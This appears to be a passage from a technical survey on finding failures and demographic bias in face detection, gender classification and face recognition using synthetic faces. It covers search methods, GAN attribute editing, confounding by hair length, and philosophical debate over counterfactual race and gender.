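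They tested face detection and gender classification by IBM and by another company, SightEngine. The error rates, in percent, were:

| Service and task | All | Black | South Asian | Northeast Asian | White | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM, detection | 8.05 | 16.9 | 7.63 | 3.96 | 3.8 | 11.3 | 2.27 |
| IBM, gender | 8.26 | 9.00 | 2.13 | 20.0 | 1.87 | 15.8 | 0.27 |
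| SightEngine, detection | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| SightEngine, gender | 2.84 | 3.39 | 0.74 | 5.85 | 1.38 | 5.14 | 0.00 |

IBM's detector missed Black faces more than four times as often as White or Northeast Asian faces. SightEngine's detector missed only a few faces, all of them Northeast Asian. In gender classification, both services made fewer errors on South Asian faces than overall, and both did worst on Northeast Asian faces. The SightEngine and gender classification results contradict McDuff and colleagues' statement that both services failed significantly more often on the African and South Asian groups.

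These figures can probably be read as error rates, unlike the failure counts from a search, because the sample seems to be balanced across the four groups. In every row, the overall rate is almost exactly the unweighted average of the four group rates, as it would be with equal numbers of faces from each group. The sample was probably less balanced by sex, since IBM's overall detection error of 8.05% fits its rates for men and women only if about 64% of the faces were men. IBM's detector missed men five times as often as women, so a group with a larger share of men would have a higher error rate for that reason alone.

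Wrong intended labels could also explain some of these errors. Seven of the checked images appeared to show the wrong gender, and six of those were supposed to be Northeast Asian men, which is 12% of the 50 images checked for that combination. SightEngine made no gender errors on women, so if half the Northeast Asian faces were men, its 5.85% error on Northeast Asian faces means about 11.7% on the men. Wrong labels could account for all of that. By the same calculation, IBM's error on Northeast Asian men would be about 40%, and wrong labels could explain only about 12 points of it. With only 50 images checked, the true mislabelling rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 24%.

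The search part of the study used IBM's service. McDuff and colleagues wanted varied failures, so they added a reward for settings unlike earlier ones:

$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,L_c + \alpha \min_i \|\Theta_i - \theta\|.$$

$L_c$ is the 0-or-1 loss, and the second term is the distance from $\theta$ to the nearest of 50 earlier examples $\Theta_i$. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two. In runs of 400 images, the search found almost 50% more failures than random sampling, and it found the most with $\alpha = 0.6$.

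The comparison with random sampling, however, is labelled as a run with $\alpha = 1$. In the printed formula, that value removes the loss term, so the search would be rewarded only for diversity and not for finding failures. Such a search seems unlikely to find 50% more failures than random sampling. Either the label is a misprint or the code used $\alpha$ to weight the loss instead, in which case the run with $\alpha = 1$ had no diversity term.

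A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, called the search "most likely an overkill" for eight possible settings. That seems right, because the search chooses only which of the eight combinations to request, while random numbers determine the individual face. Generating fifty faces of each combination would take the same 400 images and estimate every combination's error directly, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points for an error rate of 10%. The method would be more useful if it also searched the random numbers or had many more attributes to choose from.

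McDuff and colleagues also ran the search on the real photographs used to train the GAN. The search found gender errors at a 16% higher rate with generated faces than with real photographs, partly because it ran out of photographs from the groups the classifier handled worst and moved on to other groups. Mislabelled images would also raise the rate for generated faces.

A gender classifier trained on an unbalanced set of 14,000 photographs was 81% accurate on separate images. Adding 800 generated faces that had caused errors to the training set raised its accuracy to 87%. A classifier trained on a balanced set reached 92%. No run added 800 ordinary generated faces for comparison, so the gain may have come from having more faces rather than from searching for ones that caused errors.

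### Learning where to sample

Ruiz and colleagues searched a much larger space for a different kind of failure, in which a face recogniser treats two images of the same person as different people. They generated the faces with FLAME, a head model learned from 3,800 scans, and took the skin from the Basel model. Each test pair showed one synthetic person from the front and from the side. The recogniser turns each image into a vector, and a pair counts as a failure if the cosine similarity of its vectors is below a threshold (0.298 for the main network).

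Their search learns a policy, which here is a normal distribution over the generator settings with an adjustable mean $\mu$ and a fixed variance of 0.05 for each setting. In each iteration, the program draws $K$ sets of settings from the policy, renders a pair for each and tests them. If any pair fails, the search stops. Otherwise the program shifts the mean by REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning that makes better-than-average choices more likely. For this policy, the direction of the shift is

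$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (R_k - \beta)\,\frac{\theta_k - \mu}{0.05},$$

where $R_k$ is the reward for the $k$-th draw and $\beta$ is a baseline such as the average reward. Suppose the mean of one setting is 0 and two draws, 0.2 and −0.2, earn rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. With a baseline of 0.5, the formula gives 0.4, so the mean moves towards the more successful draw. A step size of 0.1 would move it to 0.04. The method needs no gradients from the renderer or the recogniser.

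The paper defines the reward as the negative of the loss. As written, this would steer the search towards faces the classifier handles well, so the sign is presumably a mistake.

The first experiment varied 15 shape and 15 colour settings. The recogniser was 99% accurate on randomly sampled synthetic people, about the same as its 99.1% accuracy on photographs from LFW. Its accuracy under the search was 36%, meaning that 36 of the 100 search runs found no failure within 200 iterations.

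A harder experiment varied 62 settings: 30 for shape, 30 for colour, plus yaw and pitch. Depending on which of the four recognisers was tested, 34% to 58% of runs found no failure. For the main network, 51 of 100 runs found a failure. The unsuccessful runs used 9,800 of the 12,587 total iterations, so a successful run took about 55 iterations on average.

Ruiz and colleagues describe this as 400% more efficient than random sampling, because the search found about four failures per 1,000 iterations and uniform random sampling found one in 1,000 faces. But each iteration renders $K$ pairs, and the paper doesn't give $K$. If $K$ was 5 or more, the search found fewer failures per rendered pair than random sampling did. The ratio is also weakly supported because random sampling found only one failure.

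Another random method in the same experiment, which drew faces from a wide normal distribution, made the main network fail 0.7% of the time, a higher rate per face than the search achieved per iteration. About a third of that distribution's values lie outside the allowed range of each setting, so unless the program kept them within it, the method may have found more failures by making stranger faces. The search's clearest advantage is over random optimisation, which makes random changes instead of learning a policy. With the main network, random optimisation succeeded in 7 of 100 runs and the policy search in 51.

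Many unsuccessful searches ended at the edge of the allowed range, on faces that were difficult but still matched. Ruiz and colleagues expect this problem to grow with more settings.

### From one failure to a region

A developer can learn little from a single failing face, but some features recurred among the failing faces, such as long noses, tucked jaws, left-right asymmetry, and very pale or very dark skin. Two of FLAME's shape settings seemed especially important. Both change a face's profile but hardly alter its frontal view, and one of them tucks in the jaw. This suggests a possible subgroup of people whose profile is hard to predict from their frontal view, but the study did not measure its error rate.

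To find how far a failure extends, Ruiz and colleagues borrowed the flood-fill method that drawing programs use to colour an enclosed area. The method lays a grid around a failing point and tests the neighbouring grid points. It keeps those that also fail, tests their neighbours, and continues until no new neighbour fails. With $n$ settings, each point has $2n$ neighbours, one step up and one step down for each setting.

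One test varied two settings, the first shape component and the first colour component, and compared a neutral frontal face with a profile with an open jaw. Only one of the four recognisers had a failure region. All four were trained on the same photographs, so the difference must come from the networks or their training methods.

Flood fill becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. A region 20 grid steps wide in each direction contains 400 points with two settings and 64 million with six. With 62 settings, the method is infeasible unless the region is tiny. It also finds only failures connected to the starting point, so each separate region needs its own starting failure. Finally, the result is a set of numerical settings that may not correspond to any description in words. For example, a range of values for the first colour component is harder to understand than a range of yaw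 angles.

### Turning failures into rules

Ul Haq and colleagues used a different method to describe the inputs that cause failures. They tested an industrial network that marks 27 points on a driver's face, such as the corners of the mouth, to help work out where the driver is looking. They counted an error as severe if it was more than 5% of the face's height or width, whichever was larger. The simulator could turn the head up to 30 degrees about each of three axes and use any of ten head models.

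Ul Haq and colleagues used an evolutionary search, which starts with random settings, combines and slightly alters the most promising ones, and repeats. For each of the 27 points, it searched for images that caused a severe error and kept the worst one. In two-hour runs, the search caused severe errors on more than 93% of the points on average, compared with 41% for random sampling. The network's average error on ordinary simulated test images was only 1.8%, which would have hidden these failures. But many of the errors were unavoidable, for example because a shadow hid the point, so Ul Haq and colleagues use the two percentages only to compare search methods.

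A search also leaves a record of every image it tried, with the settings and the error. From 3,854 such images, Ul Haq and colleagues fitted a regression tree for each point. A regression tree repeatedly splits the images by one setting, such as pitch above or below some angle, so that images in the same branch have similar errors. For one point on the mouth, the tree gave these average errors on a head model with brown skin and a broad face:

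| Pitch | Roll | Yaw | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 18.4° | Any | Any | 0.04 |
| 18.4° or more | Below −22.3° | Below 17.1° | 0.26 |
| 18.4° or more | Below −22.3° | 17.1° to 19° | 0.71 |
| 18.4° or more | Below −22.3° | 19° or more | 0.36 |

These rules describe a subgroup that an engineer can understand and generate again. Ul Haq and colleagues moved only the light in a failing image from the worst row and confirmed that a shadow had caused the error. Without that step, a reader might have blamed the skin colour or the shape of the face, since the rule also includes the head model. The worst row covers less than two degrees of yaw, so its boundaries may partly reflect which images the search tried. New images sampled evenly across the pose range would show whether such a narrow peak in errors exists.

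The search also exposed a fault in an earlier version of the simulator. The stored positions of the facial points did not line up with the skin texture, so some apparent errors came from incorrect labels.

*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) starts with real images on which a network fails and groups them using heatmaps of which neurons contributed to its output. For each group, a genetic algorithm looks for simulator settings that produce images that resemble the group but differ from one another. Two more searches then find similar images, one set on which the network fails and one on which it succeeds. A rule-learning program compares the two sets.

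Including images that the network handles correctly helps keep coincidental features out of the rules. If a search happens to produce only blue-eyed faces with the head turned 45 degrees, eye colour will look like part of the problem unless the correctly handled images include blue-eyed faces too. In tests on networks for monitoring drivers, accuracy fell by up to 80% in the regions the rules described, and retraining on images from those regions raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. Because Fahmy and colleagues start from real failures, they have better grounds than the other studies for thinking that the simulated ones matter, but they can explain only failures already present in their test photographs.

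### Comparing the searches

The five searches have different aims, so their failure counts don't show which method is best:

| Search | What it seeks | Reported cost | What it returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian, one avatar | Missed faces | 800 samples | Individual misses, compared by skin type and age |
| Bayesian, GAN faces | Errors, plus variety | 400 images per run | Errors in eight groups named in advance |
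| Learned policy, FLAME faces | Low similarity between two views of one person | Up to 200 iterations per run, each with $K$ pairs | One failing pair, or a region if very few settings vary |
| Evolutionary, driver's face | A severe error on each facial point | Two hours per run | Failing images, then rules for pose and head model |
| Genetic, from real failures | Images similar to real failures | Three searches per group of failures | Rules for simulator settings |

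For subgroup testing, the last two searches return the most useful results because they produce rules, and a tester can sample new images that fit a rule and measure the error rate. Anyone who has run one of the other searches could fit a tree to its log in the same way with little extra work, provided that the settings have understandable meanings. A tree fitted to the avatar study's six settings, for instance, could have separated the effect of skin type from that of extreme yaw.

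When the generator has few settings, a sweep or random sample is simpler than a search and directly gives error rates on generated images. A search is worthwhile when failures are rare, there are too many settings for a grid, and each image takes substantial time or compute. Those conditions also make the search difficult, because a surrogate or policy has little to learn from until it encounters failures or at least a loss that rises towards them. A graded loss, such as one based on the recogniser's similarity score, helps because it can guide the search before the first failure.

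Recent work tries to make large spaces easier to search. *AutoODD* (2025) points out that when there are many settings, a Gaussian process often rates several directions as equally promising, and the search can then stay in one small area unless it gets semantic information from an outside source. One remedy is to search over text descriptions instead of raw numbers. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) keeps the Gaussian process but searches fewer dimensions by changing only the parts of the input that most affect the target model's decision.

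*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) steers a diffusion model towards failures without needing a specially labelled dataset for each kind of control, and reports finding more informative failures than earlier generative methods. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) warns that searches in latent space often change several attributes at once or drift into areas where the generator produces artefacts. The tester then doesn't know which attribute caused a failure, or whether the classifier failed only because of the artefacts.

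## Changing one facial attribute at a time with GANs

When a search finds a face that a gender classifier misclassifies, that face may differ from correctly classified ones in hair, age, make-up and many other ways. To learn whether hair length caused the error, a tester needs two pictures that differ only in hair length. To make them with a GAN, the tester has to move the latent vector along a direction that changes only hair length.

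### Finding an attribute direction

The direction comes from a linear model that predicts people's hair-length scores $a$ from the latent vector $z$:

$$a \approx n \cdot z + b.$$

Scores run from negative (short) to positive (long), are zero at the boundary, and rise fastest along the normal vector $n$. For a yes-or-no attribute such as a beard, the tester fits a linear classifier to separate bearded from beardless faces and uses the normal vector of its boundary.

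In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) used existing labels from CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each, instead of new ratings. A photograph has no latent vector, so they trained a second network, an encoder, to estimate one. For each attribute, they took the estimated vectors of 800 photographs with the attribute and 800 without it, and fitted the boundary to 80% of them.

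### Separating hair length from gender

If most long-haired faces in the sample look female, moving a man's face along the hair direction will also make it more feminine. Suppose the latent space has two dimensions. The gender model has the normal vector $n_g = (1, 0)$ and gives positive scores to faces that look female. The hair model has the normal vector $n_h = (0.6, 0.8)$. The two vectors are not perpendicular, since $n_h \cdot n_g = 0.6$. A tester starts with a short-haired man at $(-0.5, 0)$ and tries to raise his hair score by 1.

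Moving one unit along $n_h$ does this, but it also raises the gender score by 0.6, from −0.5 to 0.1, so the new face looks slightly female. If the classifier now labels the face "woman", the tester can't tell whether the change in hair or the change in gender caused it.

Orthogonalisation removes the overlap by subtracting from $n_h$ the part that lies along $n_g$:

$$v_h = n_h - (n_h \cdot n_g)\,n_g = (0, 0.8).$$

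Moving in this direction leaves the gender score unchanged. Each unit of distance now adds only 0.8 to the hair score, so the tester has to move 1.25 units. The same subtraction for gender gives $v_g = (0.64, -0.48)$, which changes gender but not hair:

| Face | Latent vector | Hair score | Gender score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting face | (−0.5, 0) | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Moved along $n_h$ | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
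| Moved along $v_h$ | (−0.5, 1.25) | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Moved along $v_g$ | (0.5, −0.75) | −0.3 | 0.5 |

With more attributes, the program removes from each normal vector its projection onto the space spanned by the others. When Balakrishnan and colleagues edited StyleGAN2 faces, shortening the hair also made the faces look more masculine before orthogonalisation, but not afterwards. Their skin-tone direction hardly changed because it was already nearly perpendicular to the others.

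Strongly entangled attributes need long steps. If the two unit vectors in the example had an overlap of 0.95 instead of 0.6, raising the hair score by 1 would take a step of 3.2 units, which could produce vectors unlike any the GAN was trained on. The method also relies on attributes changing in a straight line through latent space, and it keeps only labelled attributes fixed, because an unlabelled attribute, such as earrings, has no normal vector to subtract.

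### A smile classifier that reacts to make-up

Denton and colleagues tested a classifier that they had trained on CelebA to detect smiles. It was 89.3% accurate on real photographs. They chose this task partly because it has few harmful uses, and partly because hair colour or age should not affect the answer.

Their main measure, score sensitivity, is the average change in the classifier's score $f$ (from 0 to 1) when the latent vector moves by an attribute vector $d$:

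$$S = \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(G(z + d)) - f(G(z))\big].$$

Classification sensitivity uses the final yes-or-no answer instead of the score. Changes in opposite directions cancel in both measures. If adding make-up turns 8% of answers from "not smiling" to "smiling" and 5% the other way, the classification sensitivity is only 3 percentage points, although 13% of answers changed. So Denton and colleagues also counted the two kinds of change separately.

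In CelebA, smiling is strongly correlated with several other labels, so a make-up direction could easily have added a smile. To prevent this, the researchers fitted each attribute's boundary on data in which the share of smiling faces was the same with and without the attribute. They inspected the results and saw that the mouth stayed nearly the same when they changed apparent age, blond hair, stubble or heavy make-up. The classifier's answer still changed for some faces with each attribute. Scores changed roughly in proportion to the size of the edit, and changed more for faces that started between 0.3 and 0.7, near the classifier's threshold of 0.5.

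If the smile really is the same in both pictures but the classifier gives different answers, one of the answers must be wrong. However, a classifier that makes the same mistake on both pictures has a sensitivity of zero, so sensitivity is not the same as the error rate.

The classifier showed a related pattern on the photographs. It wrongly reported a smile on 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy make-up and 12.3% of those without it. It missed 4.1% of smiles on made-up faces and 9.8% on the others. Faces that differed only in make-up could show whether make-up itself causes these differences, but Denton and colleagues' make-up direction often changed hairstyle or hair colour too, and sometimes added or removed a beard. They planned to measure these side effects using human judgements, but left the large-scale study to future work.

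### Attributes that change other attributes

Some side effects of changing an attribute are appropriate. Hair often turns grey as people get older, so a tester who makes a face older must decide whether to change its hair colour too. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) criticises earlier GAN methods, including that of Denton and colleagues, for ignoring such causal links.

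The method starts from a causal graph that the tester supplies, for example one in which youth affects grey hair and grey hair affects the image. It estimates from labelled photographs how strongly each attribute depends on its causes. To alter a face, an encoder infers a latent vector representing everything the labels do not cover. The program then changes the chosen attribute, updates the attributes that depend on it, and generates a new image from the same latent vector. Making a face older and its hair greyer shows the total effect of age on the classifier, while keeping the original hair colour shows only the part of that effect that does not pass through hair colour.

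Dash and colleagues tested a classifier trained on CelebA to label faces "attractive". Their bias score is the share of faces that change from unattractive to attractive minus the share that change the other way:

| New hair colour | Hair changed | Hair changed and skin made pale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0.018 | 0.158 |
| Brown | 0.041 | 0.164 |
| Blond | −0.020 | 0.073 |

Making the skin pale raised the score by 0.09 to 0.14 for every hair colour, while flipping the image left to right lowered it by only 0.009. The classifier may have reproduced the taste of the people who labelled CelebA, in which case it would be biased even if it matched the dataset's labels accurately.

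Dash and colleagues then retrained the classifier to give the same answer before and after the change. Its bias score for black hair and pale skin fell from 0.159 to 0.032, while its accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.3%. The same generator made the images for both the retraining and the bias test, so the improvement may be smaller on photographs. Dash and colleagues warn that the method needs an accurate causal graph, and they describe the method as an early prototype unsuitable for deployment.

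### A thousand grids of eight faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues used the latent-direction method to test whether gender classifiers fail on darker-skinned women because of their skin tone, a question *Gender Shades* had raised. They varied skin tone, hair length and gender together in grids of matched faces, which they call transects.

To find the directions, they generated 5,000 random faces with StyleGAN2 and had people rate them. StyleGAN2 converts its random input into a "style" vector before it draws the face, and they worked with these style vectors because attributes were easier to separate there. To build a grid, they took a random face and moved it to the point where the models predicted neutral values for all three attributes. The program got there by projecting the vector onto each boundary in turn and repeating the cycle, which took fewer than 50 rounds. From this neutral point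 $z_0$, it produced every face in the grid with

$$z = z_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} \frac{c_k}{v_k \cdot n_k}\, v_k,$$

where $v_k$ is the orthogonalised direction for attribute $k$, scaled to length one, and $c_k$ is one of two chosen scores. Dividing by $v_k \cdot n_k$ lengthens the step as needed, as in the two-dimensional example. Two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders give eight versions of the same face. The hair ranged only from short to medium, so the experiment did not test very long hair.

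They made 1,000 grids containing 8,000 faces. Five people answered each of eight questions about every one of these faces and the 5,000 used earlier to find the directions, giving about 520,000 ratings. The questions covered gender, skin tone, hair length, age, facial hair, make-up, smiling and whether the image looked fake. The raters mostly agreed, with a median standard deviation near a tenth of the scale for most attributes. Their answers served as the correct labels.

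Balakrishnan and colleagues removed fake-looking and ambiguous faces, then children and teenagers, which left 5,335 images. This weakened the matching, because grids kept an average of only 5.3 of their eight faces. If faces had dropped out independently, only about 4% of grids would have remained complete. Comparing two cells of the design therefore partly means comparing different underlying faces.

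Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two ResNet-50 gender classifiers to test, one on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a dataset designed to be more balanced. They avoided commercial systems because companies can change them without notice, which would prevent others from repeating the test.

### Errors on the matched faces

In a replica of the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, both classifiers did much worse on darker-skinned women than on the other groups, as the commercial products had in *Gender Shades*. On the matched faces, they again made more errors on women than on men, but skin tone had no consistent effect. Among long-haired women, for example, the error rates for light and dark skin did not differ significantly. The classifiers made more errors on women with short hair than on women with longer hair, while hair length made almost no difference for men.

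The classifiers also made errors on men in the matched set, with error rates at least as high as on the benchmark. These errors help the analysis, because without errors in a group, it is impossible to tell which attributes make its faces harder to classify.

Since the grids were imperfectly matched, Balakrishnan and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression for each classifier. It predicts the probability $p$ of an error from all the rated attributes at once:

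$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j.$$

Each of the 17 variables $x_j$ is 1 if the face has a certain attribute value and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is how much that value changes the log odds of an error when the other attributes stay the same. A coefficient of 1 would raise a 5% error rate to 12.5%. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age had significant effects, but the effect of skin tone was negligible.

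The regression supports a causal conclusion only if the effects add up as the formula assumes, the model includes every relevant attribute, and it leaves out attributes that are consequences of the one under study. The last condition is hard to meet for gender. If the generator adds make-up when it turns a man into a woman, the make-up coefficient may absorb some of the effect of changing gender. Bearded women are rare in any face dataset, so the separate estimates for beards and gender depend heavily on the assumption that effects add up.

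The effects of age and gender were clearly not additive. The difference between errors on men and women was fairly steady across adult age groups but changed for children, teenagers and older people. The classifier trained on CelebA often labelled small boys as female. The size of the gender gap also depends on the threshold, the score at which a classifier switches from one answer to the other. Errors on women were more common at the usual threshold of 0.5, but 0.8 gave the fewest errors overall. Moving the threshold reduces errors on one gender and increases them on the other.

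A difference described as "negligible" could also be real. With about 670 faces in each of the eight cells and an error rate of 10%, chance could hide a difference of about 3 percentage points between two cells.

### Why the portraits and the matched faces disagree

Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to hair length, a confounder in the parliamentary portraits because the darker-skinned women in them more often have short hair.

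An earlier IBM study, *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018), supports part of this explanation. The researchers rebuilt the benchmark with 1,204 portraits, changed only the brightness of the skin, and ran IBM's commercial classifier on the original and altered versions. Their simpler method shifted the brightness of all the skin pixels by the same amount. A slower method matched the spread of brightness values to that of another person's skin and gave more realistic pictures.

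Lightening the skin corrected the classifier's answer for 5 of 212 darker-skinned women with the simple method and 9 with the realistic one. Darkening it caused no new errors among 296 lighter-skinned women with the simple method and 2 with the realistic one. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin tone alone has a minimal effect. But the classifier had misclassified only about 35 of the darker-skinned women, so the realistic method corrected about a quarter of those errors. It also produced a small but statistically significant change in the darker-skinned women's average score. Skin tone seems to have had a small effect on this classifier.

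Muthukumar and colleagues also labelled the women's hair as short or long. The classifier's accuracy, in percent, was:

| | Short hair | Long hair | Share with short hair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darker-skinned women | 75 | 92 | 72 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 90 | 99.5 | 46 |

These figures suggest that the difference in hair length accounts for less than a third of the gap. They imply an error rate of about 20% for darker-skinned women and 5% for lighter-skinned women, a gap of 15 percentage points. If 46% of the darker-skinned women had had short hair, as among the lighter-skinned women, their error rate would have been about 16% and the gap 11 points. The estimate is approximate because the study elsewhere reports slightly higher accuracies for both groups. The definition of short hair also evidently varies between studies, since Balakrishnan and colleagues found almost no lighter-skinned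 women with short hair in the same benchmark.

A gap also remained when Muthukumar and colleagues cropped the hair out of the pictures. They trained new classifiers on cropped faces from CelebA, using features from two networks. With IBM's features, accuracy was 66% for darker-skinned women and 81% for lighter-skinned women. With the other network's features, it was 75% to 82% for darker-skinned women and 95% to 98% for lighter-skinned women, depending on a training setting. These results show that a gap can arise without hair. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that hair length is not the cause of the gap, which goes too far, because testing a classifier that never sees hair cannot show how much another classifier relies on it.

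To look for other causes, Muthukumar and colleagues searched for the smallest parts of a picture that were enough to make another classifier they had built classify the face as a woman's. These parts were mainly the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible make-up. In the other study, the regression on matched faces also found an effect of make-up. Muthukumar and colleagues suggest that differences in face shape between women of European and African descent contribute too.

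The matched faces are poorly suited to testing that suggestion, because nobody rated face shape. StyleGAN2 learned mostly from light-skinned faces, and its darker-skinned faces may have kept features common in its training photographs. If so, the test would have measured the effect of darker skin on a fairly narrow range of faces and missed any difficulty the classifiers have with the features of many African women.

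The unrequested beards and earrings that the generator added may also have influenced the results. The regression adjusts for the beards but not for the earrings, and the earrings could have hidden an effect of skin tone. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested only their own two classifiers on the matched faces, so the result does not show why the commercial products of 2017 failed.

### Unequal error rates and the effect of one attribute

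Even a perfect matched test could disagree with a perfect benchmark, because the benchmark keeps the differences between groups, such as hair length, that the matched test removes. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 20% of short-haired women and 4% of long-haired women, regardless of skin tone. Suppose also that in some country, 75% of darker-skinned women and 25% of lighter-skinned women have short hair. A benchmark representative of that country would show an error rate of $0.75 \times 20\% + 0.25 \times 4\% = 16\%$ for darker-skinned women and 8% for lighter-skinned women. On matched faces, half of them with short hair, the error rate would be 12% for both groups.

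In general, if skin tone has no effect once hair length is fixed, the gap between darker-skinned ($D$) and lighter-skinned ($L$) women is

$$E_D - E_L = \sum_h \big[P(h \mid D) - P(h \mid L)\big]\, e_h,$$

where $e_h$ is the error rate at hair length $h$. The gap is zero only if hair length is equally distributed in the two groups or has no effect on errors.

Both findings in this example are correct. The classifier does make twice as many errors on darker-skinned women in that country, and someone deciding whether to use it there needs to know that. An engineer who wants to fix it needs to know that hair length is the cause. The finding that skin tone has a negligible effect therefore does not refute the finding in *Gender Shades* that the products performed worst on darker-skinned women.

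Balakrishnan and colleagues note that the benchmark results suggest adding more darker-skinned women to the training data, while the matched faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, more children and teenagers, and possibly more older people. The two remedies overlap because, in the example, three quarters of the new photographs of darker-skinned women would show short hair and so would also help with the real problem.

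The claim that the measurements hold for any population is only partly true of average effects. Short hair raised errors for women but not for men, so its average effect would be larger in a test set with more women.

### Whether race and gender can change with all else equal

Some philosophers and legal scholars object to the idea of changing only a person's race or gender. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) apply this objection to causal diagrams in which sex is a cause with separate effects, such as a preference for certain university departments. These diagrams rely on the assumption of modularity, that one can alter any single link without changing the meaning of everything else.

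Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain the problem with an analogy to religion. Belief in papal infallibility and attendance at Sunday Mass are part of what Catholicism is, rather than effects of being Catholic. An individual Catholic might skip Mass, but if all Catholics worshipped at a temple on Saturdays instead, the word "Catholic" would mean something different. Similarly, they argue that many supposed effects of sex help constitute sex as a social status.

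They add that sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong only because of these social meanings. Rejecting applicants with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it lacks what makes sex discrimination objectionable, because earlobes have no social significance. A method that strips away the social side of sex to isolate its "direct effect" therefore removes the part that matters morally.

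By the same argument, if wearing short natural hair is part of what it is to be a Black woman in some society, then a test for racial bias there should not treat hair length as a confounder. A classifier that misclassifies such women because of their hair does so partly because they are Black women, even if skin colour does not affect its output.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing theories of race. If races do not exist, as sceptics hold, there is nothing to change. If social history and power relations create race, one cannot change a person's race and keep the rest of their life the same. Only the theory that race is a set of biological traits seems to allow the change, and they reject that theory as scientifically outdated. They add that "all else equal" is vague, because someone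 must choose which features of the imagined person should match the real one. For a synthetic face with darker skin, a tester would have to decide whether the nose, hair texture and make-up should stay the same.

The usual reply is that these tests change appearance, not social identity. Denton and colleagues say they alter observable features, such as a beard, that may correlate with a social group but neither constitute it nor follow from it. They refused to use CelebA's "Male" label because changing it would alter several stereotyped features at once and could suggest that men and women ought to look that way. Balakrishnan and colleagues did vary gender, but they define it as the gender a casual observer would report seeing.

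Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends experiments of this kind with a well-known hiring study. Researchers sent employers similar résumés under stereotypically Black or white names, and the names affected how many applicants were called back. The researchers changed a signal that employers use to infer race, rather than race itself, and the result is informative about racial discrimination because the names carry information about race. Weinberger's account does not require a biological theory of race, but it does require an argument that the signal is a signal for race and not for something else. That argument is harder to make for a classifier, because a neural network may respond to skin pixels without representing race.

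Critics argue that replacing race with perceived race does not solve the problem. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that researchers still have to say what race is before they can say what a perception of it is. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) claims that people often perceive race together with other features, such as social class, so researchers cannot cleanly separate race from those features. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not reject empirical tests of discrimination, but they argue that researchers have to state which features they count as part of perceiving race and what they think fair treatment requires.

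This objection mainly limits the conclusions a tester can draw. A face classifier receives only pixels, so whether its answer would change if the hair in a picture were shorter is a well-defined question, regardless of what race and gender are. But finding that skin tone has a negligible effect does not show that a classifier is free of racial bias, because skin tone is only one of the visible features people use to assign race.

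Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, recommends measuring how much two people differ in perceived social identity instead of relying on the race recorded in the data. Testers could easily do this. Balakrishnan and colleagues' raters scored skin tone but not perceived race. Asking them one more question per image would have shown whether faces with darker skin also looked like members of a different racial group or like the same people with a tan.

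## Testing face recognition with pairs of synthetic faces

Testers can score a gender classifier on synthetic faces by asking people what they see in each picture. A face recogniser is harder to test because each label applies to a pair of images and indicates whether they show the same person. For photographs, records can confirm this. Synthetic faces don't belong to real people, so testers have only the intended label, which is that two images that started from the same latent vector should show the same person. That label may be wrong if the edit that aged the face also reshaped the nose.

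People also judge identity less reliably than they judge apparent gender. They may mistake identical twins for one person, or pictures of one man at 20 and at 70 for two people.

### Embeddings, thresholds and pairs

A recogniser turns each face into an embedding, a long vector of numbers. Training pushes the embeddings of one person's images to point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity,

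$$s = \frac{f_A \cdot f_B}{\|f_A\|\,\|f_B\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The recogniser accepts a pair as the same person if $s$ reaches a threshold.

Suppose that different-person pairs have an average similarity of 0 in group A and 0.1 in group B. Same-person pairs average 0.6 in both groups, and all scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.1. The error rates are then:

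| | Group A, threshold 0.3 | Group B, threshold 0.3 | Group B, threshold 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False match rate | 0.13% | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| False non-match rate | 0.13% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

With one threshold for everybody, group B has 17 times as many false matches. A higher threshold for group B removes that difference but makes the recogniser reject 17 times as many of group B's same-person pairs. Group B's higher scores on synthetic faces may mean that the recogniser is worse at telling these people apart, or that the generator made their faces more alike.

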